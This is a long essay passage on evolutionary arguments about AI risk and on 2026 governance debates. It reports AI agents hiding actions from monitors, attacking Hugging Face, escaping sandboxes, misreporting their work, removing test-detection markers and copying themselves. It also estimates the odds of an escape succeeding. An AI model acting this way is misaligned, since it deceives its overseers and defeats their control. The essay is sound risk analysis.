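Hendrycks also wants researchers to work out how neural networks reach their decisions, so that they can find harmful plans before an agent acts on them. If the networks are too complicated for people to understand, other neural networks could inspect them. Inspection could catch agents that behave well only during tests, but developers would need a reason to trust the inspecting networks.

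Outside reviewers can help with more ordinary weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes.

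### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks thinks AIs, with help from humans, could form a coalition against anyone who tries to dominate them. He names it after the Leviathan of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, a power that people submit to in return for protection and order. Boehm argued that weaker people band together in a similar way, and that this is why humans mostly escaped the arrangement seen in capuchin monkeys, whose strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he likes. Weapons help the weak, since a small person with a pistol can defeat a much larger one.

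Hendrycks proposes that AIs combine to stop any one of them that tries to seize control. He thinks this may be our best defence against an AI that is already malicious, because laws achieve little unless somebody can enforce them. He wants developers to build the necessary infrastructure early, because the internet's designers left security for later and engineers have been patching it for decades.

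A Leviathan works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined. The other members could stop an AI with 30% of the total power but probably not one with 60%, and Hendrycks notes that power is often very concentrated. The members might also collude against humans, although he thinks AIs with different goals would be less dangerous than a single powerful AI.

AI agents have already worked together against their makers' wishes. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that the swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked systems nobody had told it to target and tried to interfere with the system evaluating it. These agents were presumably much more alike than the members of Hendrycks's coalition would be, so the incident is limited evidence about whether a mixed group would collude.

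Hendrycks thinks collusion would be less likely if AIs needed humans. He gives the example of corals, which shelter algae that give them as much as 90% of the organic material they make. Humans would have little to offer advanced AIs, so he suggests designing AIs that can't function properly unless humans are doing well. He admits that selection would favour AIs without this dependence, and he recommends it mainly as a way to gain time.

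A more basic problem is that the Leviathan protects people from one bad AI among many decent ones, whereas Hendrycks's main argument is that competition will make the whole population of AIs more selfish. If that happens, the coalition's members will be selfish too. The Leviathan can therefore support the other measures but can't replace them.

### Regulators, rights and treaties

If AI models needed a regulator's approval, as aircraft designs already do, the regulator could stop a dangerous model before customers spread it. Hendrycks acknowledges that aviation rules are "written in blood", meaning that regulators learned from crashes, and he wants AI rules to come before the disasters. But AI regulators would then lack the kind of evidence that made aviation rules so effective.

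They would also have to deal with rapid change. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Requiring approval before release partly solves this, because developers have to wait for the regulator before releasing a model, but it also gives developers in countries without such a regulator a head start.

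Hendrycks opposes legal rights for AIs over the next several decades because a right not to be deleted would limit people's control over which AIs persist. He also advises against building AIs that can suffer or otherwise deserve rights. But nobody knows how to tell whether an AI can suffer, so a company might accidentally build one that can, and denying AIs legal rights would leave it unprotected. As a compromise, the law could protect AIs from mistreatment without giving them a right to keep running, just as it forbids cruelty to farm animals but lets farmers decide which ones breed. Lawmakers would still have to resist voters attached to an AI, as many users were to GPT-4o.

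Finally, Hendrycks urges companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures". He hopes the danger from AI will bring rivals together, as external threats sometimes do in nature, and points to existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

### Would competition wear down the remedies?

Hendrycks's argument requires competition strong enough to make companies weaken the restrictions on their agents. Competition that strong should also make companies loosen their agents' artificial consciences, choose lenient inspectors and lobby against regulators. If competition is too weak to do any of this, it may also be too weak to produce selfish AIs.

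Hendrycks recognises the difficulty, since he expects less scrupulous developers to outcompete careful ones. He answers that several imperfect safeguards can work together, and that weakening selection is worthwhile even if we can't eliminate it.

The first part of this answer is weaker than it looks. Suppose each of three safeguards misses a fifth of dangerous agents. If their mistakes are independent, only eight of every 1,000 dangerous agents get past all three. If all three miss the same agents, 200 do. Selection pushes the population towards the second case because people keep copying the agents that got through.

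Hendrycks also compares his safeguards to the masks, distancing and vaccines used in a pandemic. Viruses evolve, unlike the holes in the Swiss cheese model. The Omicron variant of the coronavirus spread rapidly in late 2021 partly because it could infect many vaccinated people. Vaccines still saved many lives, so Omicron's spread is a reason to keep improving the layers of defense.

The second part is more convincing. A safeguard only has to overcome the advantage that a particular harmful trait brings, which might be small, rather than competition in general. It also matters whether every company pays for the safeguard. If proper checks cost 2% of revenue, a company that adopts them alone falls 2% behind its rivals, but nobody falls behind if the law requires everyone to adopt them. A company might therefore abandon a safeguard even though it would welcome a law making it compulsory.

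The objection is strong against measures that each developer has to maintain voluntarily, including the parliament and the conscience. It is much weaker against regulation, at least where foreign companies can't easily undercut the regulated ones. But states also compete with each other, and no higher authority regulates them.

Even bitter rivals sometimes reach agreements. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban. Seeing what software a foreign data centre is running is much harder than detecting a nuclear explosion in the sky, and Hendrycks said little in 2023 about how countries would check on each other.

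### Deterrence by sabotage

Two years later, Hendrycks proposed a different way to restrain states in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They reject a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI, arguing that armies want the abilities that are supposed to trigger it, such as hacking. They also argue that without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and do the same. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write.

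Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a model's training or, at the extreme, attack a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

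They are especially worried about AI research done without people. A company might make 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. Other states would have good reason to intervene, because the country responsible might lose control of its AI, or keep control and dominate them.

In 2023 Hendrycks wanted countries to remove the competitive pressure, but by 2025 he and his co-authors took rivalry for granted and proposed using it to enforce restraint. This partly answers the central difficulty, since a state needs no goodwill to sabotage a project that threatens it. But they also advised states to become more competitive by manufacturing AI chips and adopting AI weapons, which would increase some of the pressure he had wanted to remove.

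The strategy still includes a version of Hendrycks's 2023 story, in which companies and armies hand over one decision after another until people are "passengers in an autonomous economy". Sabotage can do very little about this, because no country is likely to attack another for letting its firms hand their purchasing to AI agents. MAIM may therefore restrain the most ambitious projects, but it leaves the everyday selection of AI agents mostly untouched. For this slower danger, the strategy relies on other measures, such as legal limits on what agents may do.

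*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising because it slows both sides, whereas a race speeds both up. But it doubts that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently, and warns of military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Developers now have another reason to build such defences, which is to contain their own AI agents. OpenAI restricted its research systems' internet access for this purpose in 2026, and this presumably also makes the systems harder for foreign states to sabotage.

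### Asking for a slower pace

The companies began to discuss slowing down together in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the group included senior executives.

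In a sentence quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories urged the American government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that if nobody lays the groundwork, it will be too late when the tools are needed. He also quoted OpenAI's endorsement, in which the company said that the world would need to slow AI "at some point in the future".

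Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Like the two countries that delegate to AI weapons, each company does better by going ahead, but all would be better off if none did. The comparison is too pessimistic if companies can watch each other and respond, because each then has a reason to keep an agreement as long as the others do.

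OpenAI had already paused some of its work unilaterally. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

In September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from isolated environments, found ways to communicate with each other and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October.

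These pauses are evidence against the view that competition leaves companies no choice. But they lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI used them to repair its security. A company can probably make up for 11 lost days fairly easily, but a lost year would be much harder to make up if its rivals kept going.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted something closer to a year. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone. He now proposed three steps that would eventually slow everyone:

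1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei put verification first because he thinks agreements between companies will work better if outsiders can check them. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

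The second step is legally difficult because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce. Amodei accepts that some of this coordination would need government support.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and thinks regulation can change those incentives. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has an interest in everyone slowing down. That is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits, though it doesn't make Amodei's plan wrong.

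### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump refused to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins" and reports that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". China's reaction is understandable, since Amodei also wants to restrict its access to advanced chips to keep it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. Neither government had held back, despite the shared danger that Hendrycks had hoped would unite rivals.

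On 29 September Trump instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to test the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is one page long and that Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

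The outside auditor is the most promising part, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government won't appoint the auditors and that there is no single testing method. If companies choose their own auditors, lenient ones may get more work, which is itself a form of selection. There is good evidence for this from another industry. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories often reported illegal pollution as just within the limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their work, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

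The accord also sets no limit on the pace of development. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep America in the lead. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei named five elements that he considers the minimum for an effective law. If a law bound every American developer, none would lose ground to the others by obeying it, although foreign developers could still gain.

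Amodei also described a way for competition to favour safety. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. In this case researchers do the selecting, and a safety practice spreads because it attracts people AI companies badly need.

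This could be a useful counter-pressure, but the evidence is Amodei's own account, and candidates can reward only the practices they know about. Thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want the job. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence while trying to raise standards, which encourages its competitors to do both.

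## 2023 to 2026: whether AI development is natural selection or breeding

People decide which AI systems to build, copy and delete. That looks more like breeding than natural selection, and breeders usually get roughly the animals they want. This objection is as old as the idea of machine evolution. Butler's professor answered it by comparing people to the bees that pollinate clover. The comparison explains how machines could reproduce through us, but not why we couldn't choose differently.

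In an appendix, Hendrycks argues that competition often forces our choices, so he sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection. He adds that breeding AIs for safety has limits, since people may notice a bad trait only after they already depend on the agents that have it.

Hendrycks says that anyone who considers natural selection negligible here has to argue that AI will adapt slowly, that there won't be many different agents and that they won't compete much. He asks too much of his critics, because any one of these claims could be enough. For example, if the agents are all identical, they can compete fiercely without evolving.

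Competition constrains breeders. For decades dairy farmers chose bulls mainly for their daughters' milk, and a farmer who refused would have struggled to match his neighbours' prices. Holstein cows came to give far more milk but were harder to get pregnant, which no farmer wanted. Hendrycks expects AI firms to end up with unwanted traits in much the same way. But when infertility became expensive, American breeders added fertility to the index they use to rank bulls, and fertility began to recover. Breeders can therefore sometimes correct the bad side effects of choices that competition forced on them. Hendrycks must also explain why such correction would fail with AI, for example because agents hide the trait or because their victims have no say in which agents people copy.

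### Retention "without developmental bias"

In the same appendix, Hendrycks adopts Godfrey-Smith's stricter conditions, which require variation in a trait to be "retained without developmental bias". Copying must therefore not push the trait steadily in one direction, but AI developers push traits on purpose, a difficulty Hendrycks doesn't discuss. In the earlier example of the Price equation, rule-breaking died out once developers corrected enough of the copies, even though selection favoured it.

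Engineering of this kind fails the stricter condition. That doesn't refute Hendrycks, because his precise conditions are sufficient but not necessary for natural selection. Selection still acts when transmission is biased, but we can no longer predict how a trait will change from what selection favours alone. The bias doesn't always help, either. GPT-4o flattered its users partly because of a change in its training.

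Whether AI development is closer to natural selection or breeding probably varies from trait to trait. Developers select strongly for traits they measure, such as accuracy. They exert much less consistent pressure on traits that nobody tests, and for those AI development may come fairly close to natural selection. Hendrycks is mainly worried about these untested traits.

### Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the Lewontin conditions. But they argue that populations can meet these conditions to very different degrees, and that Hendrycks's conclusions hold only for some of these populations.

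They borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith called Darwinian spaces. It places each evolving population on a kind of map according to several features. In one region are clear cases of Darwinian evolution, such as animals that inherit small random changes from their parents. Further out are marginal cases. Empires grow at different rates but don't have offspring in any clear sense, and most computer viruses copy themselves but don't mutate. AI development differs from the clear cases in several ways:

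| Feature | Clear Darwinian cases | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often deliberate redesign, sometimes in large leaps |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| Copying errors | Rare but regular: up to about one per 10 billion DNA letters in animals and plants | Unclear how much they will matter beside deliberate changes |
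| What determines which variants spread | Surroundings with no aim | People who can partly foresee the results |

Boudry and Friederich argue that selection weakens when companies borrow freely from each other, because their lines of descent mix. This is true of selection among lineages, but borrowing can also help a trait spread. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to other species, which makes resistance a worse problem for hospitals.

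Foresight is the feature that matters most to Boudry and Friederich. In blind selection, a variant spreads only if it does well now. An engineer can accept a worse design this year because it will lead to a better one, or abandon a profitable design because of where it is heading. People can use foresight both when they create variants and when they choose among them, and Boudry and Friederich consider the choosing more important. Plant breeders sometimes bombard seeds with radiation to cause random mutations, but they still decide which of the plants to grow.

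They argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses a minimal one to show that it applies to AI, and a narrower one, blind selection, to show that it produces selfishness. The charge is largely fair, because the lions, liver flukes and cuckoos in his paper are all wild animals, not bred ones. He tries to connect the two meanings with his claim about forced choices, but he would have to show that markets favour the same traits as life in the wild.

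### Domesticated doesn't mean safe

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich say that AI is thoroughly domesticated by this standard. People decided to build GPT-5 and release it. GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

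Domestication can meet all three Lewontin conditions and still favour the opposite of selfishness. People have long killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so in many breeds the docile ones left more puppies. Boudry and Friederich think it is misleading to say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate us into copying them by giving it floppy ears, when a breeder already wants floppy ears. Their point weakens Hendrycks's broadest use of "selfish", which covers almost any AI that spreads because people like it.

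They add that domesticated animals can be dangerous. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army that breeds its AI weapons for lethality controls their reproduction as completely as those dog breeders did.

Breeders can also create aggression by accident. If they choose the individual hens that lay the most eggs, they may favour birds that do well by bullying their cage-mates. In a study published in 1996, the geneticist William Muir instead chose whole families of hens by how well they did when caged together, and the share of hens dying each year fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations. A firm that scores each AI agent separately could likewise favour agents that take resources from the others. In both cases people control reproduction, but they select for something slightly different from what they want.

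Boudry and Friederich concede that AI's opacity makes such mistakes more likely. They compare AI developers to breeders before modern genetics, who could see an animal's traits but not what caused them. Potatoes bred this way sometimes turned out to be poisonous. One American variety, the Lenape, made excellent crisps, but growers had to abandon it around 1970 because it contained too much of a natural toxin. Breeders could recover because the harm was easy to trace and not deliberately concealed.

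Boudry and Friederich doubt that competition makes such recoveries less likely. They cite aviation, as Hendrycks does, and nuclear power. Some critics expected rival energy companies to cut corners on safety, but nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, such as losing its coolant, whereas AI has far more uses and nobody has a complete list of its dangers. They reply that none of this gives AI a reason to become selfish and that more uses will bring more tests, but new uses often arrive before anyone has written tests for them.

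Boudry and Friederich have two answers to the worry that an AI might fake docility to survive selection. The first is that this reasoning is circular, because such an AI must already be selfish. This isn't a serious problem for Hendrycks, since faulty training could produce the first few selfish agents. The second, better answer is that a Darwinian version of the story requires selfishness to build up over many generations without the developers ever noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

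Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about one case. Animals that escape human control and breed by themselves "go feral", and AI systems could do the same by copying themselves without supervision. If the copies varied and competed for computing power or money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off.

Even then, they suggest, very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of being shaped by blind selection. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the AIs would plan by their own criteria. Planning also doesn't end competition, since governments can foresee an arms race and still join it.

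### Breeders and ecosystems

The clearest statement of the opposite view is *Evolvable AI*, a paper that Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Müller studies how viruses evolve, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry wrote a standard work on the major transitions in evolution with John Maynard Smith. The three discuss AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, and think such systems may soon emerge from current trends.

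Müller and colleagues distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but they are much less confident that AI will stay domesticated.

They also think evolving AI could become dangerous long before it matches human intelligence, just as viruses are dangerous without any intelligence. It could also evolve quickly. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, AI will be able to inherit acquired traits, unlike a blacksmith's children, who don't inherit his muscles. It will also be able to improve by design without waiting for useful mutations. They warn that the result could be a new major transition in evolution, an event on the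 scale of single cells combining into animals. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight of these in nearly four billion years.

Part of their evidence comes from decades of experiments with evolving programs. The best known is Tierra, the world of self-copying programs that Hayles discussed. The biologist Tom Ray built it around 1990 and started it with an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Before long, much shorter programs appeared, parasites that couldn't copy themselves but used their neighbours' copying instructions. Some hosts became resistant, and then other programs evolved that exploited the parasites. The parasites spread without anyone asking for them or rewarding them, because shorter programs take less time to copy.

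Tierra shows that selection without a breeder can produce selfish programs, but it started with a self-copying program in a world designed for copying. In *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, 2026), self-copying arose spontaneously among programs that were also given problem-solving tasks. The tasks affected how the programs copied themselves, and the copying changed how their problem-solving evolved. So a human can set the task and still not fully control what evolves.

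Programs in breeder scenarios can misbehave too. *The artificial life lesson*, by adaptivesoftware, describes GenProg, which repairs software by evolving changes to it. When GenProg had to fix a program that sorted lists, it made the program return an empty list, which counted as sorted because it contained nothing out of order. In another case, its score depended on matching a file of correct answers, and it produced a program that deleted the file. Like the hens, these programs did exactly what the score rewarded, though they weren't competing to survive in the wild.

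An experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria comes closer to the hidden build-up that Boudry and Friederich doubted. He wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. After a while, copying in the population sped up anyway. The programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying when they received them, without any awareness of being tested or prior plan to deceive. But Ofria noticed, and he could change the test because the programs were confined to his computer.

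### Chess programs, crops and cigarettes

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Breeding cows for milk doesn't help them outwit farmers, but breeding AI for intelligence reduces the advantage that keeps people in control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of the Quillette essay, Boudry replies that people have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program only has to understand chess. An agent that runs a company's computer systems has to understand passwords, monitoring and what its managers will object to, and it could use that knowledge to get around them.

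Müller and colleagues also say that domestication assumes a central breeder. Anyone can download a model with open weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and modify it, so users, hobbyists and criminals all take part in selection. Boudry answers that domestication never had a central breeder, as thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops, often without meaning to. Having many different breeders also makes it less likely, in Boudry's view, that all AIs will become selfish in the same way.

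He is right that selection by many breeders isn't blind selection, but one breeder may be enough to cause a disaster. The harm from a careless dog breeder mostly stays local, but a modified AI model can spread around the world within hours because anyone can copy it.

Boudry compares platforms that select AI for holding people's attention to tobacco companies, which made cigarettes as addictive as they could. The harm is real, but it comes from people pursuing profit and not from blind evolution. This dispute is partly about words, since the harm is the same either way, but it affects the remedy. A government can fine a company that chooses a harmful trait, but there may be nobody to fine if a program is spreading by itself.

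Boudry's best counterexample is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues cite it as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. The system keeps the useful new versions and uses them to make more. Its developers reported in 2025 that its score on one set of programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. Boudry points out that people chose those problems, so they still determined which agents left descendants. He is right to call this breeding, but the developers didn't entirely get what they wanted. They described one agent that was supposed to stop inventing the results of tests it hadn't run, and instead removed the markers they used to detect the inventions.

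Both sides expect feral AI to be hard to eradicate. If an attempt to delete it misses some copies, the survivors will tend to be those best at avoiding deletion, just as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks the likely result is a long arms race, because antivirus companies have for decades kept computer viruses from causing a true catastrophe, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

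The comparison with computer viruses is weaker than he suggests, since he notes in his own paper with Friederich that most computer viruses don't mutate. People have to write the new strains. Parasites are also less likely to spare their hosts when they can live on others. For example, a fungus that infects hundreds of amphibian species has probably wiped out about 90 of them.

### The exchange in PNAS

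Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for PNAS, arguing that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close AI is to dangerous Darwinian evolution. They responded on 2 July 2026 with *Reply to Boudry*. It begins with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. They also find it alarming that Hendrycks, with his background in AI, and their own team of evolutionary scientists arrived at similar fears. Agreement across fields is some evidence, but they cite Hendrycks, so they didn't reach their view in complete isolation from his.

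In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that precaution can also kill people. Denmark and other countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of rare blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve stricter treatment, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The disagreement over precaution therefore matters most for broader and more expensive rules, such as limits on open models.

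Müller and colleagues also argue that even a breeder scenario can go wrong, because people will have to judge complicated AI by its behaviour, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts this risk but says that all breeders worked this way until recently. That is true, and it shows that breeding can succeed without an understanding of the animal's inner workings. But an overlooked flaw in a model can do more widespread harm than one vicious bull, because the company may copy the flaw into every office that uses the model.

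They disagree most about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire new abilities, including the ability to reproduce with variation. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't intend to deceive either, but moths that fool birds leave more offspring. He argues that a deployed language model gains no such reproductive advantage from deception. When it lies in a story about a rogue AI, it is continuing the story, much as it would declare its love in a romance.

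This describes some experiments quite well, but it is less convincing for models that misreport their own work on ordinary tasks, as OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra did. Boudry's claim that a model's propagation in no way depends on whether it deceives people also seems too strong. A running copy may have no descendants, but a company decides which version to release and build on, and users' approval helped get the flattering GPT-4o update released. Still, Boudry says AI companies invariably select against deception once they see it, and OpenAI's decisions to withdraw that update and shelve Astra support him.

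The underlying disagreement is about goals. Boudry says evolved creatures have persistent drives tied to their own survival, while AI systems have narrow goals that people gave them and will otherwise "just sit there impassively". *Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, likewise warns against expecting engineered systems to behave like organisms whose minds evolved to serve reproduction. But some companies now run agents for hours or days on a single instruction, and such an agent can cause trouble without a survival instinct if it has a task and a way of getting around obstacles. One of Boudry's readers made a similar point about the Hugging Face attack and suggested that it had already blurred the line between domesticated and feral. The attack was certainly a failure of control, but breaking into a company isn't reproduction. An attack becomes Darwinian only if it leaves behind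 copies that vary and compete.

### Finding the line

Regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems unless they can tell when an AI has crossed from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five things:

- whether the system can start new copies or instances by itself
- whether its instructions, memories or code persist from one version to the next
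- whether it can change them
- whether some versions do better than others, for example by earning more or avoiding detection
- whether it has access to tools such as a web browser, rented computers or robots

The first four are more or less the Lewontin conditions with reproduction added, and the last measures how far a population could get. Rana and Singh also want developers to record the ancestry of their agents and follow firm rules, such as never letting an agent rent computers or deploy itself without supervision. Those rules are fairly easy to check, but selection pressure is much harder to measure, and many ordinary business agents already keep memories, rewrite their instructions and browse the web. The proposal might therefore work best if regulators concentrated on unsupervised copying, the item on the list that ordinary businesses need least.

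Müller and colleagues go further. They want humans to have central control over AI reproduction, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control must be "absolute and complete". It is too late for that with open models, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Governments could still try to control the largest models and ban people from building agents that copy themselves.

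### Copying without people

The UK's AI Security Institute tests the separate skills an AI would need to reproduce by itself, such as obtaining money and computers, copying a model's weights and keeping the copy running. The best models' success rate on simplified versions of these tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The institute still thought in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. In that year's tests, they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

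Success rates on separate skills overstate the chance of completing the whole job. If an escape takes four steps and each works 60% of the time, the chance that all four work is only about 13%. But an agent that could try ten times without anyone stopping it would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. Models have also improved since 2025, so the institute's judgment may be out of date.

Müller and colleagues cite more direct evidence. In experiments reported in a 2025 paper by Xudong Pan and colleagues, 11 of 32 AI systems created a separate running copy of themselves, some without being explicitly told to. In another source, models could copy themselves to other machines by exploiting security flaws. Müller and colleagues say that this ability isn't itself a product of evolution but makes the ecosystem scenario possible. That is a fair summary, since the copies might start to evolve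 if each kept its own memories or rewrote its own instructions.

Escaped copies would also have to survive long enough to replicate. As with an infectious disease, their number grows only if each makes more than one successful copy, on average, before somebody deletes it. If a copy survives 10 days but takes 20 days to make another, the population dies out.

Large models need expensive hardware. DeepSeek's R1, an open model from 2025, has 671 billion parameters and takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, so it needs at least nine AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2.50 an hour per chip, one copy would cost about $540 a day, which it would have to earn or steal. Pan and colleagues found that some models small enough for a personal computer could copy themselves too. These could hide on far more machines but would be less capable.

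Selection among escaped copies might therefore favour small models that need little computing power over more intelligent ones. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's genetic material in a test tube with everything it needed for copying, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh tube. After 74 transfers the molecules had lost 83% of their length, because shorter ones copied faster and no longer needed the genes for infecting bacteria. Escaped AIs would keep their intelligence only if it helped them obtain more computing power than it used.

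Feral AIs would also depend on people for hardware. A program can copy its weights but can't make a chip or repair a power station, and robots are a long way from running the whole supply chain. People could in principle get rid of feral AI by switching off every computer it might be using, but hospitals and banks would be relying on those computers too. People and the AI would therefore depend on each other, as Butler's machines and their owners did.

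### Humans and AI as one organism

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues that humans and AIs could become a single unit on which selection acts. The other writers discussed so far have all assumed that the two would remain separate populations. Such mergers have happened before. The mitochondria that power our cells descend from free-living bacteria, and now neither they nor our cells can live alone.

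Rainey's main requirement is inheritance. Suppose each child receives a personal AI containing algorithms copied from its parents' AIs. If some combinations of person and AI have more surviving children than others, and the children inherit from both the person and the AI, selection can act on the combination. The copying could be a cultural practice, so the AIs would not need to evolve a way to reproduce. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) develops the idea and argues that growing interdependence could lead to selection on the human and the AI together.

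The comparison with mitochondria resembles Butler's view of machines as extra limbs, but it also gives a reason why a machine might keep serving its owner. Mitochondria pass almost entirely from mother to child, so a mitochondrion that kills its host before she has children leaves no descendants. An AI that could spread only through the children of the person using it would be in the same position.

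Current AI isn't inherited like this. A family's assistants mostly run on the same few models as everyone else's, and a company can replace all of them overnight. Selection therefore has little variation between families to act on, and a human generation lasts far longer than any AI product. If an AI can also spread between strangers, selection does less to make it good for any particular family, just as a flu virus can spread whether or not its host has children. Rainey's scenario would therefore require people to keep their own line of AIs for many generations and stop them from spreading in other ways.

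Joining with AI also wouldn't guarantee that humans remained dominant. Over time, mitochondria lost nearly all their genes, many of them to the cell's nucleus, and human mitochondria have only 37 left. If AI took over most of the decisions in such a partnership, people might survive as a dependent part of it, as mitochondria do in our cells.
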